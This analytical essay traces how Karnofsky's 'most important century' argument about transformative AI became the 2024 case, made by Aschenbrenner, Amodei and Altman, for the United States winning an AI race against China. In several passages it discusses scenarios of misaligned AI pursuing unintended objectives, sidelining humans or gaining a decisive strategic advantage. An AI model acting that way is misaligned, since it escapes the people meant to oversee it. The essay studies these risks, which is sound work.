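# How the "most important century" argument became a case for winning an AI race against China

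## What was the "most important century" claim before 2024?

The "most important century" claim is that AI developed this century could set the course of civilisation for a very long time, giving people alive now unusual influence over what comes after them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and at the time co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for it in 2021 in a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but in 2024 several writers used similar premises to advise one country. The best known of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "the United States must win". Most parts of the later argument had already appeared in 2021, some of them with warnings.

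### From automated science to a lasting civilisation

Karnofsky begins with AI that could do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He calls it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA would count as transformative AI, a broader term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

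The next step in the argument is an explosion in productivity. *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, explains it with a feedback loop. For most of economic history, more resources meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more resources, so growth sped up. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore the loop, because resources can buy more AI systems and those systems can produce more ideas. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation sends productivity to infinity this century. Physical limits would prevent that, but Karnofsky concludes that the world could reach those limits within decades, whereas people who imagine such a future at all tend to place it 500 or 10,000 years away.

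The last step in the argument is that the result could last a very long time. The explosion might produce what Karnofsky calls digital people, fully conscious people who exist as software and could be copied, sped up or reset. They would not need to age or die. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a later Cold Takes overview, he points out that whoever sets up their virtual environment could program it to return the whole community to an earlier state if, for example, someone new came to power. With that tool, a regime might stay in power indefinitely instead of eventually being replaced, as regimes are today. Digital people could also live anywhere a computer can run, so their society could spread through the galaxy. That society might be a permanent dictatorship or have permanent human rights, and early choices could settle which. Alternatively, the future might be run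 by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue objectives their makers did not intend.

This is the most speculative part of the argument, and the claim depends on it. A burst of invention that left the future open would still be an enormous event, but it would not give this century any special influence on people a million years from now.

Karnofsky counted the interests of everyone, including the "huge numbers of people to come". In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on Cold Takes, he wrote that the world was very short of people trying to get the best long-term outcome for the whole world. He contrasted this attitude with more common ones, including the wish that "my home country leads the world in AI research".

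### What Karnofsky expected in 2021

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (August 2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These were the views of one fairly bold forecaster before ChatGPT existed. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* set out the estimates behind his figures, and two of those estimates appear below beside a deliberately conservative one.

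| Estimate | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The biological anchors method estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford it. The semi-informative priors method uses only how long people had tried to build such AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The survey was less reliable than its row suggests, since slightly different wording produced much later dates.

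Karnofsky used two further guesses to get from a forecast about AI to a claim about the century. If transformative AI arrives, he gave at least even odds that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least even odds that whatever took their place could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the two-thirds chance of transformative AI by both odds gives at least a sixth, which is consistent with his overall estimate of 15 to 30%. Karnofsky therefore thought the claim was more likely false than true, but held that a chance of this size deserved urgent attention.

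One objection is that somebody in every century could say this, and nearly all of them would be wrong. If human history contains between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen one has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky accepted this way of reasoning but replied that this century should not be treated as a random one, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and the effort to build AI is only decades old. He conceded that the odds before counting such evidence were about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

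### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does essentially all cognitive work at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe a scenario in which cheap, generally intelligent machines replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early superintelligent systems then build better ones, and the acceleration spreads to medicine, energy and the rest of the economy. They assume that such machines arrive and ask what would follow.

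Bostrom also uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more specifically as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper critical of Bostrom, reconstructs his argument that a system whose intelligence grows explosively is likely to gain this advantage over every rival, and would then determine the fate of everybody else.

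A company, a small group or an AI system could hold this advantage, as well as a country. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, describes Bostrom's scenario as a single AI project getting so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers scenarios in which an AI system itself gains the advantage, or a corporation or small group makes a critical breakthrough and takes control of the future. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes a state, an elite group or an individual gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against the rest of humanity. In the 2014 book, Bostrom recommended that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted that any one project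 could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world, because he thought innovation was too widely distributed.

Some readers nevertheless applied the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to states. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after it built the atomic bomb, had it been willing to attack Soviet cities. Another commenter doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace thought the scenario was plausible for a country that made up a large fraction of the world, but much harder for a small group.

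### Caution and competition

Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about what to do if the stakes are this high. He called them frames and warned that they often lead to opposite recommendations.

The caution frame is about how people build transformative AI. Its central fear is that they do so too fast or too carelessly, under pressure to race. Karnofsky ranked the possible transitions from worst to best:

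1. Misaligned AI. Systems with objectives of their own expand through space in pursuit of them, and humans end up sidelined or extinct.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. Rival coalitions have AI or digital people that can copy themselves without limit, and each expands as fast as it can to gain influence over the others. This could end in war, or in permanent rule by one digital person and their copies.
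3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and strike deals, for example on how many digital people each may create and in which region of space.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to delay every irreversible step, and people take a long time to decide together what future they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the Long Reflection.

Karnofsky allowed that adversarial maturity could turn out worse than misaligned AI if it handed power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. But his advice followed from the ranking. Someone in the caution frame would try to build trust between major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the international conference that works to reduce the risk of military conflict, and would argue against hawkish foreign policy. They would discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and ask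 laboratories to think harder before publishing results or scaling them up. Delay would allow more time for diplomacy and for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

The competition frame focuses on who develops PASTA first. If it appears first in one country, that country's government could make many of the decisions about the resulting explosion of new technologies, and the people running the leading laboratories could also have unusual influence. People who hold this view fear that the leader will be an authoritarian regime, or a government that misunderstands the risks or wants to entrench one group's power. They might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up laboratories whose leaders they trust. They often favour moving as fast as possible and taking an adversarial approach to other countries, which is largely what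 the caution frame warns against. Karnofsky could not name any government that he felt great about trusting not to entrench one group.

Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition. He argued that helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a bad outcome with impersonal causes, and that people are too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured country or company can also be lucrative and exciting. The fear of falling behind a frightening rival is visceral, whereas misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. He offered no data for these observations about psychology and incentives. They give a reason to distrust the popularity of the competition frame, but they don't show whether the frame is right.

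His more substantial reason was that misaligned AI and adversarial maturity seemed to him a lot worse than the other transitions. He worried that too much competition would lead people to play down misalignment and rush out unsafe systems. How much weight this reason deserves depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Someone near the bottom of that range has good reason to care mainly about who wins. Karnofsky was unsure how hard alignment would be and put "serious weight on both frames".

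He also described a position that combines them, in which a person whose main worry is misaligned AI might still want to move fast now, so that one country gains a clear enough lead to slow down later and take care. Bostrom had already argued in his paper on openness that, in a tight race, a leader that pauses to work on control may lose its lead to a less careful developer.

### The national branch of the argument

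The case for national competition therefore developed in this literature well before 2024. Karnofsky's overview of transformative AI issues contains its central calculation. If AI can compress hundreds of years of technological progress into a few months, a country that builds it a few months early could be, in effect, hundreds of years ahead. He compared the possible result to the period when a few smallish European states took over much of the world, and wrote that who leads is "enormously important". In the same passage he raised an alternative: two equally matched parties could agree in advance to share resources and territory instead of fighting over everything. He did not know whether anyone could enforce such a deal, and had not seen much work on it.

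Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggested that people might prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, if that actor could use it to stabilise the world when a catastrophic failure of coordination threatened. They also warned that a race to superintelligence could lead developers to cut safety research and refuse delays for testing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that talk of such a race was spreading, and that China and other states were announcing ambitions for global leadership in AI. Karnofsky credited much of his thinking to conversations with three people, including Dario Amodei, who later wrote one of the 2024 essays.

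Karnofsky recognized that his message could easily become an argument for racing to build AI. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, part of a follow-up series on Cold Takes, he imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The friend takes in only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and rushes to help the people or countries they like build it first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen several times. He worried especially about national security communities, where he expected the reaction to be "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first".

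## How did the 2024 essays get from superintelligence to national dominance?

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published on 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as close and dangerous, and concludes that the United States must build it first. This is roughly the reaction Karnofsky had feared. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also argued that year for keeping democracies ahead, Altman in a Washington Post article in July and Amodei in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. They argue much more briefly, without many of Aschenbrenner's premises, and give the government a smaller part.

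### Aschenbrenner's background

Aschenbrenner, then in his early twenties, had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety research document and that OpenAI considered this a leak of sensitive information, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then launched an investment fund focused on AGI alongside the essay. Lawfare, which covers national security law, noted that he was raising millions of dollars based on the same thesis and urged policymakers to examine his assumptions closely. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

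Aschenbrenner had ties to the community in which Karnofsky's claim had circulated. He began his career at the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* mentions his roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that Karnofsky's two organisations helped to build. In a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his former colleague shared some key beliefs with "LessWrongers" but had a noticeably different style. (LessWrong is an online forum whose users had discussed AI risk for years.) These ties make the overlap in ideas unsurprising, but they don't show that Aschenbrenner set out to restate Karnofsky's claim.

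He was also writing for different readers. Another article in Fortune (2025) compares the essay's purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", the 1946 message in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat.

### The argument in outline

Most of the argument is in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. As a set of premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

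1. Superintelligence would put billions of automated researchers to work, and they would compress a century of military technology into less than a decade.
2. A gap of 20 to 30 years in military technology is enough for a crushing victory, as the Gulf War showed.
3. The leader's advantage would probably be large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.
4. The leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year, so it would outproduce its rivals as well as out-invent them.
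5. China can compete, by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.
6. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.
7. A treaty to hold back would be unstable, because either side could quickly break out of it and would gain enormously by doing so.
8. Therefore the United States must win. It should keep a lead of about two years, spend some of that lead on safety, and offer its rivals a deal once they can see that they have lost.

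The expected dates make this urgent, because it would hardly matter which country had the best laboratories in 2024 if superintelligence were several decades away. Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected superintelligence by 2030. Karnofsky's forecasts three years earlier had been far more cautious.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology have held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile by Stephen Witt that lists several: spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027, AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, traditional software firms would struggle, and Chinese spies would target AI companies. Witt says all of this has occurred. Aschenbrenner has since brought his dates forward. In a November 2026 letter to investors,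 he expected "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, adds that he expects roughly three years' worth of progress in 2027, because AI has begun to speed up its own development.

This record supports the beginning of the argument much more than the rest. Apart from the one about spies, these forecasts concern what AI can do and how much companies will spend on it. They don't settle whether a lead in AI would let one country dominate the others.

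### From faster research to military dominance

The military claim depends on a lead in AI becoming a lead in weapons. If automated researchers make a century of progress in military technology in under ten years, each year brings more than a decade of progress. A country two or three years ahead would then have weapons at least 20 to 30 years more advanced than its rival's.

Aschenbrenner's example of a gap of that size is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders, but the American-led coalition had rough parity at best. It won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq, and tank losses at 31 for the coalition and more than 3,000 for Iraq. He attributes this to guided munitions, early stealth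 aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of them "godlike" technology. But both sides had already built and deployed their equipment, so the war is evidence of what a gap can do, not of how quickly a research lead would create one.

Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of only months could be decisive. The conversion above isn't enough to support this, since at ten to one a three-month lead equals only two and a half years of technology. The claim also depends on a very rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. And the first superintelligent systems would have to be useful as weapons almost immediately, for example by hacking into a rival's military and shutting it down. He calls this version "plausible", but says without qualification that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

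Nuclear weapons are an obstacle because a country that is losing a conventional war can still threaten to destroy its attacker. Nuclear states protect that threat with a second-strike capability, forces that could survive a first attack and retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome this capability. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers that now rely on concealment. Millions of tiny, stealthy drones could locate and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can already work, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped. He adds that there may be entirely new methods, such as a way to deactivate warheads remotely.

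If he is right, the leader could defeat any rival, even one with a nuclear deterrent, while suffering little harm itself. This decisive military advantage is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which need not be military.

The economic premise would give the leading country more weapons as well as better ones. Once AI has solved robotics, Aschenbrenner expects machines to do physical as well as mental work, and growth could then reach tens of percent a year. He gives no exact figure, but an economy growing at 30% a year would be almost 14 times its original size after a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3%. A country growing at the faster rate could build millions of interceptors and billions of drones, and a rival that copied the designs would still lack the factories to produce as many.

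He admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow all this down, but he argues that a decisive advantage wouldn't require getting close to those limits.

### Why he thought China could catch up

Aschenbrenner thought China had a clear path to challenging the American lead in AI, even though that lead looked safe in 2024. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the leading laboratories were American or British. He agreed that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI would mean for national power.

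Part of that path is building chips and data centres. China had shown that it could make 7-nanometre-class chips, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100 processor. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B, made this way, delivered a third to a half of the Nvidia equivalent's performance per dollar. He thought China could manage despite this. Fabricating the logic chip accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so even much more expensive fabrication would add fairly little to the total cost. He conceded that it was an open question how many such chips China could produce.

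He expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than chips. The trillion-dollar computing cluster he foresaw for the end of the decade would need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous ten years, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown. He complained that American projects could spend a decade in environmental review and permitting.

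The risk of theft is the other part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and he thought the American advantage in algorithms could soon be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. That would be a comfortable lead if the algorithms stayed secret. But he considered security at American laboratories so poor that Chinese agents could easily steal the key ideas, and he predicted that the laboratories would leak crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

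One objection is that stolen ideas are of little use without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed them. Aschenbrenner replies that running a very large training job does take hands-on skill, but Chinese engineers already have it. He says they lack the algorithmic recipe, which one person could explain to another in an hour-long call.

A spy could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give China a finished copy. If the stolen system could do AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took less care over safety.

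The evidence here is mostly about what China could do. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that its government might be incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the Communist Party and regulate it heavily, but he wanted the United States to plan for a full Chinese effort anyway. His estimates also imply that America could best preserve its lead by protecting what it already had, and he did put security first, writing that "most of all" the country had to lock down its laboratories.

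### Why America has to be the winner

A large enough military and economic prize would give every government, including China's, a reason to race. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win because of what a dictatorship could do with superintelligence.

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic forces that obey one leader perfectly, along with AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent and detect lies almost without error. Such a regime would remove nearly every historical threat to its survival. The danger feels much nearer than in Karnofsky's version, which involved digital people, because it relies on robots and surveillance.

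He supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and so wants institutions that can experiment and correct their mistakes. He also writes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, although he thinks its record gives little reason for trust, citing the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. But he says that anybody who held this much power would find it hard to resist using it. Much of his argument depends on his hope that the plurality the Constitution's framers designed for will survive in the United States.

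Aschenbrenner calls the hope of avoiding a race through an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the risks seriously only when they believe superintelligence is near, and that by then they will also believe that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating.

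He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons under those agreements, so a secret programme to build more would not have let either side overpower the other. Disarmament is much less stable when countries cut to very few weapons or when technology is changing fast, because a small head start can then be decisive. His examples include the naval limits after the First World War.

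Here he needs the stronger claim that a lead of only months can be decisive. If a lead took years to turn into military dominance, a country that discovered cheating might have time to respond.

With treaties ruled out, Aschenbrenner relies mainly on a large lead for safety. A leader two months ahead would have no margin, but one two years ahead could delay for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion, or move computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research. The United States could also use its lead to bargain. Once China and other adversaries saw that they would lose, America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He wants the United States to make this offer partly to keep desperate rivals from attacking or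 sabotaging the Western effort at the last moment.

His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons, an arrangement backed by American military power. The analogy is imperfect because the United States did not get the Soviet Union to give up its arsenal this way.

### The government project

In *IV. The Project*, the next chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to react late and then all at once, as Congress did in early 2020, when it went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it. He also cites the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government set up a committee, and Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort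 didn't begin until December 1941.

Aschenbrenner has in mind something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which wouldn't necessarily require the government to nationalise anything. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, perhaps as a joint venture with the big cloud companies, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. After the dangerous early period, companies could develop civilian uses, much as Boeing drew on its military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

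He argues that no start-up could do this job. Keeping out a determined Chinese intelligence service would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, as well as physical protection for data centres. The head of a private laboratory with superintelligence might be powerful enough to overthrow the government. Commercial rivalry could also push the laboratories to hurry at the worst time. He imagines researchers with ambiguous safety measurements wondering whether to delay a training run for three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions.

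Aschenbrenner isn't sure that the government would be competent either. He prefers it on conservative grounds, because courts, laws and military norms have restrained the state for a very long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Aschenbrenner would model the project's inner circle of allies on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons. He would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and NATO members for their industry. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects.

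He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But in the chapter he also calls the project the only sane option and argues that if the government is going to step in anyway, it had better do so early. Readers could easily take the forecast as a proposal, and a similar proposal soon had official backing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions both his "influential manifesto" and a congressional commission's formal recommendation of a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

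### "AGI realism"

Aschenbrenner sums up his outlook in *V. Parting Thoughts* under the name "AGI realism". It has three tenets:

- Superintelligence is a matter of national security, because it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has ever built.
- America must lead. It cannot simply pause, and it must build the computing clusters at home and keep its secrets from China.
- "We need to not screw it up." People could use the new technology to destroy one another or could lose control of AI, but these dangers are manageable if serious people prepare for them.

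He offers this realism as an alternative to two camps. He credits the "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, with foreseeing AGI, but thinks their calls for an indefinite pause are unworkable and that they ignore the authoritarian threat. The "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, want AI to advance as fast as possible. He accuses them of denying the risks by denying that AGI is coming at all. He writes that the smartest people in the field have converged on realism, but doesn't name them.

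This resembles the position Karnofsky had described, of moving fast now to gain a lead and slowing down later. Aschenbrenner is much more committed to it. He writes that American leadership is realistically "the only path to safe AGI".

He is more modest about his forecasts, saying that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong and that his scenario is the most likely of many. But he attaches no probabilities to the steps, and "must win" is a strong conclusion to draw from so many of them. If each of the seven premises above had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be slightly less than even. That calculation is too harsh in some ways. Very fast AI research would make several of the premises more likely at once, and a weaker case for leading would survive even if, for example, nuclear deterrents remained intact. The argument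 would suffer more if the premise about treaties were false, because a workable agreement would be a direct alternative to racing.

### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's proposal takes up a few paragraphs of an essay that is mostly about the good AI could do. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. It might even help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China, but it did not. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

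His "current guess" at how to do this is what he calls an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use the resulting advantage, which might only be temporary, to pursue "robust military superiority". It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the benefits than to keep facing a stronger opponent.

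Amodei credits the name "entente" to a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. The physicist Max Tegmark criticises the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He writes that it was gaining support among national security and AI safety people, and that some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei's military claim is vaguer than Aschenbrenner's. He writes of superiority but doesn't say that the coalition could disable a nuclear deterrent. His plan may not require this, since it relies on isolation and inducements as well as force. His political aim is more ambitious. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment after the Cold War when liberal democracy seemed to have triumphed. Democracies would use their better AI to counter autocratic propaganda and to provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block.

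A Chinese leader might find Amodei's terms harder to accept than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would guarantee non-interference to a defeated rival, whereas Amodei's coalition would offer its rivals prosperity but also help their citizens get around the censors.

### Altman's article

In *Who will control the future of AI?* (25 July 2024), Altman presents a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits widely and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option", he writes. He told Axios that the democratic world needed "to win here" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

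He warns that authoritarian governments that took the lead would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build more advanced cyberweapons. These dangers are more ordinary than permanent dictatorship or a disarming nuclear strike. He compares AI's importance to that of electricity or the internet and does not argue from superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, so his case for American leadership could hold even if Aschenbrenner's forecasts failed. But it gives much less reason to believe that second place would be fatal, so "no third option" seems stronger than his premises allow.

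He asks the United States to get four things right:

1. Companies and the government should protect AI models and training data from theft.
2. Public-private partnerships should build many more data centres and power plants, and the country should train more AI researchers and engineers.
3. The government should set clear rules on exports, foreign investment, and which chips, data and code may go into data centres abroad.
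4. The world should develop new ways to agree on norms for AI, with attention to safety and to poorer countries.

Most of this would have suited OpenAI, which needed the data centres and the electricity. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, discussed the article alongside complaints from Elon Musk and others that OpenAI had given up its aim of benefiting humanity to pursue commercial success. A self-interested argument can still be right, and the same caution applies to Amodei's argument and, because of his fund, to Aschenbrenner's.

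Altman is the most conciliatory of the three on China. He says that agreeing on global norms will require engaging with China and keeping up a dialogue. He mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, as possible models. He doesn't explain how this engagement would work alongside a coalition meant to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

### Where the three versions differ

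| | Situational Awareness | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of government | Takes the lead in a merged national project by 2027 or 2028 | Cooperates closely with private AI companies and with allies, and restricts adversaries' access to chips | Helps companies with security and infrastructure, and sets export and investment rules |
| Offer to China | Non-interference and peaceful benefits, once the US is clearly winning | A share of the benefits for adversaries that stop competing | Continuing dialogue on global norms, with no specific bargain |
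| How safety enters | A lead of about two years leaves time to slow down | The strategy itself does not rely on a safety argument | Reducing risks depends on the democratic vision prevailing, with global safety norms as one of four tasks |

The writers disagree about the government's role partly because they expect AI to be different things. Leaving AI with a start-up looks reckless if it will soon be the most powerful weapon in the world, but if it will be more like electricity, the government can build power lines and set rules while companies do the rest. Amodei falls in between, since he makes military superiority an explicit goal but still has private companies do the work.

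Altman and Aschenbrenner split in the same way over open models. Altman wanted developers in partner countries to have easy access to open-source models so that the coalition would grow. Aschenbrenner thought openly releasing the most advanced systems would give China superintelligence, and he would accept open models only if they were a couple of years behind those systems.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on safety, because he needs the lead to give developers time to be cautious. Amodei writes in his introduction that he spends much of his time on AI risk, but his case for the entente is about democracy and human rights, so it would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy. Altman says that people cannot maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks unless the democratic vision prevails, but he doesn't explain how that would make the systems themselves safer.

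OpenAI has since put more weight on international institutions. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, said the United States could use its lead to build a global governance body that might include China (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). That July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give the technology to countries and companies that followed its rules. He said it could guard against commercial pressures "that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei called for mandatory safety testing the same month (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). He still wanted to slow China down with tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

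## What changed when the claim was restated as national security?

Aschenbrenner kept most of Karnofsky's picture of the technology but gave different advice. Both writers expect AI to take over scientific research. They think the resulting burst of progress could let a regime last indefinitely, and that people could lose control of the AI systems. Aschenbrenner also wants an outcome that is good for more than just Americans. In the conclusion of *Situational Awareness*, he writes of a duty to "the free world" and to "all of humanity".

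The differences are easier to see side by side.

| | Karnofsky (2021) | Aschenbrenner (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose future is at stake | Everyone's, including people who may live long after this century | That of the United States and the "free world", and through them everyone else's |
| Main threat | Misaligned AI, and rivalry between coalitions | China or another dictatorship getting superintelligence first, with loss of control as a danger to manage on the way |
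| Time horizon | Consequences lasting billions of years, from technology with about even odds of arriving by 2060 | The next few years, with superintelligence by 2030 |
| Success | Countries negotiate or, better still, put off irreversible steps while people reflect | America is about two years ahead and its rivals accept its terms |
| Remedies | Diplomacy, delay and alignment research, perhaps combined with helping a careful developer to lead | Fast construction, secrecy, a government project and a coalition, then a deal once rivals can see they have lost |

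The most important change was in what counted as the threat. Karnofsky saw rivalry itself as a danger. He ranked a world of competing coalitions second worst, so calming the rivalry would make the future safer. Aschenbrenner treats the rivalry as fixed and sees losing as the danger. His fear of losing control of AI then becomes a reason for speed, because he relies on a lead to allow time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites him as an example of people who turn misalignment into an argument for racing.

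The shorter time horizon makes waiting look much riskier. A two-decade delay that improves the odds of a good outcome matters little if the consequences last for billions of years, but if a rival could win by 2030, a country needs a lead to delay even six months. Early dates alone don't imply that one country should race to win, though. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and doubts that anyone can control it has more reason than Karnofsky had to want everybody to stop.

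None of Karnofsky's four outcomes is a victory for one country. An American victory could lead to any of them, depending on whether the United States kept control of its AI and what it did next. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain looks a little like Karnofsky's "negotiation and governance", except that one side would dictate most of the terms. The national security version of the argument no longer includes a pause, or a treaty signed while the result is still in doubt, among its remedies. Lawfare has published a more general criticism of this narrowing, that race framing turns every policy choice into a zero-sum sprint and leaves out the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive.

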